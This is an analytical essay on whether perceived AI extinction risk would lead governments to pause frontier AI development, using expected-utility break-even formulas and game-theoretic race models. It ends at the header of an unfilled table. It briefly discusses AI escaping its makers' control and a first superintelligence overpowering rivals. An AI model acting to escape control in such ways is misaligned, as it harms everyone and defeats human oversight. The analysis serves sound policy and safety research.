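# Perceived AI extinction risk and governments' willingness to pause frontier development

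## The question and the concepts it needs

Many developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence think it could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to govern its own future. Governments could in principle pause that work, and one might naturally expect them to do so once the danger looks bad enough. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has expressed a similar hope. He considers the risk fairly high but thinks that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it.

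The wording comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column that paraphrased Pichai's June 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman asks him how likely AI is to destroy civilisation. Pichai gives no number. He says it is very tough to organise all of humanity around one goal, the way a chief executive can organise a company. But if p(doom), the probability of such a disaster, really is high, he says that sooner or later "all of humanity is aligned" in preventing it, and he sees a "self-modulating aspect" in this. He thinks the underlying risk is "actually pretty high" and has faith that people will rise to meet it.

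Pichai describes a point at which people come together, whereas Axios describes a steady relation in which each increase in danger makes a response more likely. Pichai also speaks of humanity making progress against the danger, without mentioning governments or a pause. When an open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, he would not commit to the idea, as Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune. So the claim that governments become more willing to pause as their leaders come to fear catastrophe goes beyond what he said. It is still the version that matters for policy, because hardly anyone except a government could make every developer in a country stop.

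Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, argued the opposite in 2024. He predicted that governments that take the danger seriously will also see that economic and military predominance is at stake, and will race harder. A sceptic can reject both predictions by arguing that leaders do not act on such probabilities at all. One reader made this argument in a comment on the essay, writing that "actual decision-makers don't make decisions with utilitarian math".

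### What a pause would ask of a government

A pause is a deliberate, temporary halt to frontier development, meaning the building of AI systems more capable than any that exist. It is unilateral if one state halts alone and mutual if rivals halt together. One example is the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), nobody was to train a model larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time, for six months. Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market. The institute suggested using the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a rough proxy for its capability, so a pause could forbid training runs above a set amount.

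The signatories wanted a verifiable halt, imposed by governments if companies would not agree to one, but they did not explain how verification would work, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. This is a large gap for a government, which would have to choose the threshold, find every cluster of computers able to exceed it, and order companies to leave very expensive hardware idle or put it to other uses. During the pause it would give up whatever wealth and military advantage the next systems would have brought, and it would want to know whether its rivals had really stopped too. The Future of Life Institute responded to the worry about rivals by saying that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, which is true only while the leaders are more than six months ahead. The institute also conceded that the safety arrangements it hoped for would take longer than the pause.

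Governments have milder options than a pause, such as a slowdown, in which frontier development continues at a lower speed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was one of several industry leaders who called for a slowdown in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

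A licence lets a developer go ahead only after meeting a condition. Amodei has proposed something close to this, in which frontier models would have to go through technical tests, as aircraft do under the American aviation regulator. A safety rule can require much less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Amodei classes as transparency legislation, make developers disclose how they handle risk but let them decide how fast to develop. These categories can overlap, since a licence that no developer could obtain would amount to a pause, but the distinctions matter for interpreting the evidence. A government that passes a disclosure law after hearing a warning has responded to it without showing that it would pause development.

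### What p(doom) measures

Researchers use p(doom) as shorthand for a person's estimated probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Fridman, who put his own figure at about 10% in the Pichai interview, was asking about the destruction of human civilisation, first by artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any task) and then by superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The number is a degree of belief, since we have no record of earlier civilisations that built superintelligence, and so no survival rate to calculate it from. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that 10% can be a researcher's way of expressing enormous uncertainty, while people outside the laboratories hear it as they would an aircraft engineer's odds of a crash.

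Two people who quote the same figure may be talking about different events. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Amodei told Axios there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes that people survive. Disaster could also have different causes. A terrorist might use AI to design a biological weapon, or a system might escape its makers' control. Halting the training of new models does more to reduce the risk of losing control than the risk of someone misusing existing models.

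The period an estimate covers matters at least as much. One official might put the chance of extinction at 10% over the next ten years, and another might put it at 10% over the next hundred. If the danger is the same every year, the first estimate implies a chance of about 65% over the century (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while the second implies only about 1% over the coming decade. Although both officials say 10%, they disagree roughly tenfold about the danger during the period in which either of them is likely to hold office.

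A p(doom) estimate can also be ambiguous about whether it already assumes that people will respond to the danger. Pichai thinks the underlying risk is high but is optimistic because he expects people to respond. Anyone who expects governments to step in at the last moment will report a low p(doom) for that reason, and those governments would be mistaken to treat the low figure as grounds for doing nothing. Amodei similarly objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology. It may also depend on how fast they build it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an arms race could itself lead humanity to lose control of AI. A government deciding whether to pause therefore needs to estimate both the chance of catastrophe if it goes ahead and the chance if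 it pauses.

### Expected utility

Expected utility is the standard way to turn probabilities into a decision. For each option, one multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. An expected-utility maximiser picks the option with the highest sum.

A driver can pay £4 for parking or risk a £40 fine. If the chance of meeting an inspector is 5%, parking without a ticket costs £2 on average (0.05 × £40), so not paying is the better choice. If the chance is 20%, the average cost is £8, so buying the ticket is better. At 10%, the two options cost the same on average. Utility is needed because money is an imperfect measure of what matters to people. For a driver who couldn't pay the rent after a £40 fine, the fine is more than ten times as bad as the ticket, so buying the ticket becomes the better choice at some probability below 10%.

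For a government, the ticket is whatever it gives up by pausing, and the fine is the catastrophe. Something like Pichai's claim then follows almost automatically for a decision-maker acting alone, because the case for caution gets stronger if the bad outcome becomes likelier and nothing else changes. But a rise from 5% to 10% won't necessarily change anyone's choice. That also depends on how the person values the prize and the loss, so two leaders with the same p(doom) can reasonably choose differently.

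The comparison fails in one important respect, because a parking ticket protects the driver whatever other drivers do. But a government that pauses while a rival keeps building remains exposed to the rival's AI and may also fall behind.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) uses it to model the AI race between the United States and China. In the two tables below, states A and B each choose to pause or race. The numbers rank each state's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

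The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have preferred the 3 from a mutual pause. The mutual race is the only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices in which neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. A promise to pause does not help, since each side gains by breaking it.

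*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how such a ranking can arise when two states decide whether to build nuclear weapons. Building lowers a state's payoff by 1, but a state that builds while its rival does not can take 2 from the rival. The lone builder therefore gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, they reach a standoff and each loses 1. If neither builds, both stay at zero.

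Many people describe the AI race in similar terms. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that each side's rational choice is to ignore the risk, because extinction would affect everyone but only the winner would gain supremacy.

The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma in a single comparison:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
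| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt, each side prefers a mutual pause to racing against a rival that has paused. The game is named after a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter goes for the stag if he trusts the other to help, and otherwise settles for a rabbit. The game has two equilibria. If each side expects the other to pause, both pause, and neither gains by breaking the arrangement. If each expects the other to race, both race, and this outcome is as stable as it is in the prisoner's dilemma.

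Nuclear weapons are an example here too, when the decision is whether to use them. In the same essay's figures, a state that strikes first loses 2 because of retaliation, while a state that is struck first loses 5. If both strike, each loses 4, and if neither strikes, neither loses anything. Each therefore prefers to hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but to strike if it is sure its rival will. The essay argues that a high enough chance of catastrophe turns the AI race into a game of this second kind. Even if that is right, a mutual pause would be sustainable but not guaranteed, because a mutual race would still be an equilibrium and each side would still need good evidence about the other.

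Much of what politicians and journalists say about the race fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance, asked whether the government could step in to stop an AI danger, wondered what would happen if America paused and China did not, and spoke of ending up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. That is a fear of pausing alone, which is the worst outcome for a country in both games. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* calls the situation a "prisoner's dilemma" because a general slowdown would be good for all, but any company that stopped by itself could lose ground to its competitors. The same is true of a stag hunt. The two games differ in whether a player would still want to race if it were certain that the other had stopped, and Vance's remark doesn't show whether he would.

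### From belief to action

Whether a leader's fear of catastrophe leads to a pause depends on three things. First, the leader has to think the catastrophe likely enough, and soon enough, to matter. Surveys of officials and the public give some idea of how many people do. Second, the leader needs a reason to act, which depends on the drawbacks they expect from a pause and how much danger they think it would remove. Third, the leader has to consider how a rival would respond, because a reason that would be sufficient if the state had no rivals may not be enough in a race. Models can clarify the second and third, but only by showing what follows from their assumptions.

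After that the leader has to judge the situation, and real leaders may not weigh probabilities the way the models assume. They may also assume that someone else is handling the problem. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes people in the AI industry who expect regulation to fix the problem and policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their AIs under control. It singles out Pichai's remark as an egregious example of the industry's view. The last step is political action. A president or party leader who has decided on a pause still needs officials who can enforce it, a legislature or legal power that permits it, and enough support to keep it in place while companies and rival states push to resume.

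## How large a risk should stop one government acting alone

Suppose a single government controls all frontier development, so that nobody else can continue if it stops. No real government is in that position, and rivals change the answer, but this case shows how much caution the fear of catastrophe can justify by itself.

### The break-even probability

The simplest choice is between building advanced AI and never building it. Let G be what the country gains if its AI turns out safe, and L what it loses in a catastrophe, with both measured from a future without advanced AI. If the chance of catastrophe is p, going ahead has an expected utility of (1 − p)G − pL. Never building is worth zero, since it is the starting point for both measurements. The two options are worth the same when p equals

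p* = G / (G + L).

This is the break-even probability, p*. A government that maximises expected utility builds if it thinks the probability of catastrophe is below p* and refuses if it thinks it is above. If a catastrophe would be 9 times as bad as safe AI would be good, p* is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, p* is 1%.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% should therefore go ahead if the loss is 9 times the gain and stop if it is 99 times. A warning that raised the estimate from 2% to 8% would change neither decision, because both estimates lie between the two thresholds.

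### How economists estimate the acceptable risk

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) calculates how much extinction risk would be worth accepting, using economists' estimates of what people will give up to avoid death. A typical estimate puts a year of American life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carry a one-off chance of killing everyone when it launches.

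How much risk is acceptable then depends mostly on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. Economists describe this with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however rich they already are. At 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a ceiling that no amount of money can lift. These are the highest risks of extinction that Jones finds worth accepting:

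| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, well-being has a ceiling, so unlimited wealth adds little. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of ordinary American life is worth 6 units and a year of unlimited wealth is worth 7. G is therefore 1 and L is 6, so the break-even probability is one in seven, or 14%. The figure in the table is half of that because Americans would keep getting richer without AI, so they have less to gain from it.

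Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more. If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk would exceed 25% even for very cautious people. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra money does, and they directly offset the chance of dying early.

Jones also has a simpler model in which the danger continues for as long as the AI is in use. With growth of 10% a year, a 1% annual risk of extinction and a risk aversion of 1, the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, the best policy is to shut the AI down immediately. Both risk figures are illustrative, but they show how a modest change in perceived danger can reverse the decision of a government near its threshold.

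In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) accept far less risk. They assume that safe AI would run the whole economy and raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and a 3% annual discount on the future, they would build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. The limit falls to about 0.001% at a risk aversion of 2 and rises to 45% at a risk aversion of 1.

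Risk aversion explains only part of the gap between these results and those of Jones. Jones fixed the value of a year of life at six years' consumption, whereas Growiec and Prettner derived it from their formula. Their published results imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption in the baseline case, and that people today already have more than 99% of the greatest well-being the formula allows. Under these assumptions, AI can improve life by less than 1%, which justifies little risk. Using Jones's value in the same calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The tiny figures are therefore weak evidence that a sensible government would refuse a risk of 1%.

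Growiec and Prettner also warn that a few politicians or company heads may make the decision for everyone. These people may be much less risk averse than the public and so accept more danger.

### What a pause has to achieve

A pause postpones AI instead of ruling it out, so a government can't use the break-even probability to decide whether to pause. The decision depends on what the pause changes. Let V be the value of having safe AI now and L, as before, the loss from catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is p₀ if the government proceeds at once and p₁ if it pauses first, and the delay reduces the value of safe AI by a fraction r.

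Proceeding at once is worth (1 − p₀)V − p₀L. Pausing first is worth (1 − p₁)(1 − r)V − p₁L. Subtracting one from the other shows that pausing wins when

(p₀ − p₁)(V + L) > r(1 − p₁)V.

The left side is the benefit of the lower risk, since the pause raises the probability of safe AI by as much as it lowers the probability of catastrophe. The right side is the loss from the delay, which the country suffers only if its AI turns out safe.

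A government that faces a higher risk can have less reason to pause, if pausing would lower that risk by less. With V = 1, L = 9 and r = 0.05, if a pause lowers the risk from 30% to 29.8%, the left side is 0.002 × 10 = 0.02 and the right side is 0.05 × 0.702 = 0.035, so the pause is not worthwhile. If a pause lowers the risk from 5% to 3%, the left side is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0485, so the pause is clearly worthwhile.

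At 30%, however, that government would do even better by never building, because the risk is three times its break-even probability. The formula compares building now with building later, so it applies only to a government that will build eventually. A leader who thinks the risk is 30% and will stay there has a reason to ban development permanently, but not to pause it for six months.

Fatalism removes the case for pausing for the same reason. If safety research is hopeless, p₁ equals p₀, so the left side is zero and a pause isn't worth any positive cost. The permanent ban remains an option, unless the leader also believes that somebody will build the technology even if it is illegal. A leader who holds both beliefs could put p(doom) at 90% and still see no reason to act.

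A higher p(doom) does strengthen the case for a pause if safety work removes a fixed share of the danger. A pause that removes a tenth of the risk cuts a 30% risk by three percentage points but a 2% risk by only 0.2. With the same values of V, L and r, such a pause becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of just under 5%. In this form, Pichai's idea holds for a government without rivals, but the government's decision also depends on how well it believes safety research works.

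The same distinction matters for spending on safety, the subject of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head of about $85,000. But the right amount to spend also depends on how much of the danger the money removes. In the paper's main example, the risk of extinction is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. If the risk is low and the spending ineffective, the best amount can be nothing. If funding research would reduce the risk as much as a pause at a lower cost, a government would have less reason to pause.

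*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) concludes that people who come to believe in a danger of extinction will be less willing to invest in preventing it, because they care less about a future they may not live to see. Having children softens this effect for ordinary deaths, because parents value a future that their descendants will enjoy, but nobody's descendants survive extinction. In the model, a family line of constant size discounts each future year by the annual risk of extinction. If that risk is 0.1%, a benefit 50 years away keeps about 95% of its value. If it is 2%, the benefit keeps about 36%.

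The paper derives this conclusion from its model's assumptions and does not test it on real people. It also makes an exception for measures that people expect to lower the risk itself, such as a pause in dangerous AI development. This exception covers much of what a government would be deciding. The impatience argument, a milder version of the fatalist's, applies to the danger that a pause leaves in place, because that danger reduces the value of surviving a little longer.

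### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that the harm from delay includes the deaths of people who are still waiting, as well as lost economic growth. The harm would look small if it were only lost growth. Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote one of the first books on the dangers of superintelligence, compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette, since disease, ageing and other causes already kill 170,000 people a day.

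He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. He also supposes that superintelligence could hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. In the break-even formula, G is then 1,360 years and L is 40, so building superintelligence at once raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

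That is still a choice between now and never. When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the danger over time, his formula gives these waits as the best for people's life expectancy:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 4 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 5 years |

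The percentages in the top row are shares of the remaining risk. A 50% chance of extinction doesn't justify any wait if research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, because other causes of death reduce people's chance of a long life faster than the research increases it. If research removes 10% each year, the same chance of extinction justifies waiting nine years. If it removes 50%, four years are enough to eliminate most of the risk.

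Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress just after AI matches human abilities, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. A government should deploy sooner if the system keeps passing safety tests and wait longer if it keeps failing them. This advice conflicts with pausing frontier development today, which on his assumptions would improve safety less than pausing later.

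A badly designed pause could raise the risk. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a halt, so that AI advances explosively once the halt ends. An exemption for national security could shift development to the military, where fewer outsiders could see it. A temporary halt could also become permanent, which by his figures would deprive people now alive of most of the life they could have had.

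His results depend heavily on the 1,400 years. As he acknowledges, few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, even though the bet leaves their life expectancy unchanged. When he allows for this caution, the best waits become somewhat longer. Doubt that superintelligence would end ageing is a stronger reason to reject the 97%, because most of the gain depends on that assumption.

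Jones leaves delay out of his calculations, although he says it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends Jones's model to include the option of a pause. After a 2025 correction to its code, the results included cases in which pausing for some time is best.

### Whose lives count, and whether extinction has a price

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive today. Including future generations would change the result a great deal, since extinction would prevent them from ever existing, while a delay of a few decades would affect them very little. In a 2003 paper, he showed that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they make its survival more likely.

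But concern for the future can also favour taking more risk. Jones finds that when AI brings unlimited wealth but does not lengthen lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the model then includes the longer lives of future generations. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whether safe AI would improve the distant future.

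People alive today also have different interests. Someone who is old or seriously ill may die during a pause, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for the risk to fall. Poor people have less to lose and more to gain from AI. Bostrom therefore thinks a government that prioritizes the worst off should generally want AI sooner.

Whether a government counts foreigners' interests can matter even more. Suppose an American government expects its own citizens to receive all the gains from safe AI, while a catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth. If the loss to each American is 9 times the gain, the break-even probability is 10% when the government counts only Americans. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so counting everyone equally multiplies the loss by 25 and lowers the break-even probability to about 0.4%. If foreigners shared the gains equally, the break-even probability would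 stay at 10%.

All these calculations give extinction a finite value, which some people think is a mistake. If extinction were infinitely bad, the break-even probability would be zero, and no government could justify building advanced AI while there was any chance of it causing extinction. A government would also have to make any sacrifice for even the smallest reduction in the risk. But if refusing to build AI left humanity exposed to another cause of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic, both options would carry an infinite expected loss, and expected utility could not rank them.

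Placing a finite but enormous value on all future generations leads to similar trouble. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) point out that it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. The 15.8% of GDP in Jones's example supports them, since it includes no value for future generations.

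Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may still underestimate how bad extinction would be. As Jones notes, his method treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, since a country that loses a tenth of its people can recover. Economic data can't show how much worse it is, so a government has to make a moral judgement. If it decides that extinction is twice as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, a loss of 9 times the gain becomes 18 times the gain, and the break-even probability falls from 10% to about 5%.

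## When two rival governments would both rather pause

A government with a rival can't remove the danger just by pausing its own development. Several researchers have built models to find out when two such governments would pause anyway.

### When disaster was no worse than defeat

In one of the earliest models, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams compete to build the first powerful AI and have no option to pause. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of a successful AI and a 30% chance of a disaster.

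A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how hostile the teams are. A team therefore loses only the prize in a disaster, and the most hostile teams think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

If two such teams don't know their own or each other's abilities, and dropping all precautions is just enough to make up for the largest possible gap in ability, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile, they take full precautions and the danger disappears. At the original level of hostility, learning each other's abilities raises the two teams' risk from 50% to 67%.

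These results depend heavily on the limit on how bad a disaster can be. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider worse disasters, but their method extends to them easily. If a disaster were twice as bad as winning is good, the two hostile teams would take full precautions. Later models drop the limit, which explains most of their disagreement with the older view of the race.

### How rising danger changes the game

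*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, also gives both states the option of not building. If neither builds superintelligence, nothing changes, and each gets 0. Winning the race with a safe AI is worth 1, and losing to a rival's safe AI costs 1. If both states race, each has an even chance of winning. Whoever wins then loses control of its AI with probability p, which is a shared catastrophe, a disaster that harms both states equally. If the catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, one state's payoffs are:

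| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0 | −(1 − p) − 9p |
| **State races** | (1 − p) − 9p | −9p |

A state that races alone has a 1 − p chance of gaining 1 and a p chance of losing 9. If both race, the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from being beaten cancel out, leaving only the risk of catastrophe.

When p is 5%, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, racing is worth 0.5 and pausing is worth 0. If the rival races, racing is worth −0.45 and pausing is worth −1.4. Both states would be better off with a mutual pause than a mutual race, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When p is 20%, racing against a paused rival is worth −1, so the state prefers to pause if its rival does, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

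The change comes at 10%, which is also the break-even probability for a lone government with the same stakes. The two probabilities match because a government whose rival has paused is in the same position as a lone government.

Hunter Ash, a critic of AI treaties quoted in the essay, argues that a pause makes no sense unless p(doom) is "well north of 50%". In this model, the game changes at 50% only if a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race, as Armstrong's most hostile teams believe.

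The change would stay at 10% even if the harm from losing, Ash's main worry, rose from 1 to 5. That figure depends on whether a state would race against a rival that has paused, and a state in that position can't lose because it has no competitor. The harm from losing appears only in the right-hand column of the table.

The cost of losing the race affects how much trust a pause requires. When p(doom) is 20% and losing costs 1, a government does better by pausing if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause too. If losing costs 5, it needs to be 71% sure. A higher p(doom) lowers the trust required. If losing costs 1, a government needs to be 81% sure of its rival when p(doom) is 12%, but only 11% sure when it is 50%. A higher p(doom) therefore continues to make a pause easier after the game has become a stag hunt, but a mutual race remains an equilibrium in all of these cases.

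*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two competing companies and suggests that its model may also apply to states. When the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each company wants to stop if and only if the other stops. The paper then considers what happens when each company suspects that its rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

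Two company heads have expressed the preferences of players in a stag hunt. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. By November, however, Amodei opposed a pause.

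### A rival that is certain to race

Fear of extinction does much less to make a government pause when its rival will race whatever happens. When p is 20%, pausing alone is worth −2.6 and racing is worth −1.8. The advantage of racing in this situation is always 1 − p, which shrinks as the danger grows but reaches zero only when catastrophe is certain, so even a government that put p at 99% would race.

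This happens because the danger is the same whether one state races or two. If the rival will build superintelligence anyway, joining the race changes only who benefits if the AI turns out safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same behaviour among companies. Once enough of them compete, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a company even if it stayed out, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

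The LessWrong essay's argument depends on the assumption that the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it, so the losing state's AI never matters. A comment on the essay points out that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, a state might prefer to pause even while its rival races.

If the loser's AI is just as dangerous as the winner's and the two risks are independent, joining the race adds a second chance of catastrophe. In that case, with the payoffs in the table, pausing becomes the better response to a racing rival once p exceeds 11%, just above the 10% at which a mutual pause becomes stable. The threshold rises to 22% if the loser's AI is half as dangerous as the winner's. If it is a tenth as dangerous, no value of p is high enough to make pausing the better choice.

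Whether a state should pause alone depends heavily on how bad losing would be. If the harm from losing is set at 5 instead of 1, and the loser's AI is as dangerous as the winner's, a state pauses alone only when p exceeds 43%. So a government could reasonably pause while a determined rival races, but only if it believed that a second AI project adds substantially to the danger and that living under the rival's safe AI would be bearable.

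### A slowdown instead of a halt

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, study a choice between two speeds. Each country can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risk. Exactly one of them is certain to develop it first, so even the cautious option is a slowdown rather than a pause. The one-shot version of the model has four quantities:

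- A is what the country that develops AGI first gains.
- B is what the other country gains from adopting AGI later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5, since accelerating helps.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates.

Two countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of coming first. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, one country's expected payoffs are:

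| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps to baseline** | 60 | 40 − c |
| **Country accelerates** | 80 − c | 60 − c |

Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating adds 20 and costs c. Accelerating is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does if c is below 20, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 20, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. In general, racing dominates when

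(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The first bracket is how much accelerating improves a country's chance of coming first, and the second is the first-mover advantage. If x rises to 0.4, so that cutting corners gives a country less of a lead, mutual restraint is stable when c exceeds 8.

In the right-hand column, where the rival accelerates, the shared cost c appears in both rows, so it doesn't affect the choice. Accelerating is better by 20 however large c is. Abraham and colleagues get this result by assuming that one accelerating country creates all the extra danger. They acknowledge that strategies could change if a second one added more. In this example, a country would hold back against an accelerating rival if its own acceleration added more than 20 to c.

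Fear of coming second makes restraint harder here, unlike in the LessWrong model. If B falls from 20 to 0, the shared cost has to exceed 25 instead of 20. The models differ in what happens when both sides hold back. Neither government has to worry about defeat while a true mutual halt lasts, because nobody wins. If they only slow down, somebody still wins, so each has a reason to improve its chances. An agreement that only slows the race therefore leaves more temptation to cheat than one that stops it.

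The shared cost, c, also differs from p(doom) because it reflects only the danger that acceleration adds. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 400 and accelerating raises its probability by 3 percentage points, c is 12 and both countries race. If accelerating raises the probability by 8 points, c is 32 and mutual restraint can last.

Root also begins with a prisoner's dilemma. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. He finds conditions that could support cooperation only when he adds cumulative existential and systemic risks.

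### Thresholds for leaders and laggards

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a catastrophe has to be before a state would pause. They allow one state to be ahead of the other and calculate two danger thresholds for each. Above its cooperation threshold, a state pauses if its rival also pauses, and above its unilateral threshold, it pauses even if its rival races. The two states are in one of four "strategic worlds", depending on where they stand relative to these thresholds.

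In the Safe Harmony scenario, pausing is rational for both states. In Preemption, each state fears its rival's victory more than the danger from AI, so the only stable outcome is a race. Trust is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if it expects the other to pause too. Subversion can arise when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

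The authors set the risk from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers, and vary how bad a catastrophe would be. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the first-mover advantage. A pause makes a state's AI completely safe but slows its development. If both states pause, one of them still wins with a safe AI, so a pause in this model is closer to very careful development than to a halt.

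For equal rivals, the formulas in the paper's appendix reduce to these two thresholds for C, the cost of a catastrophe:

Cooperation: C = W(1 − e^(−p/σ)) / (2p) − 1

Unilateral: C = (1 − p)W(e^(p/σ) − 1) / (2p) − 1

Here p is the chance that a racing state's AI causes a catastrophe if that state wins, and σ is uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, a slight advantage in speed almost decides the race. Roussel and colleagues do not give worked figures for equal rivals, but putting W = 1 (the winner takes everything) and σ = 0.1 into their formulas produces these outcomes for one state:

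| Risk from racing | Rival | Safe win if state pauses | Catastrophe if state pauses | Safe win if state races | Catastrophe if state races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
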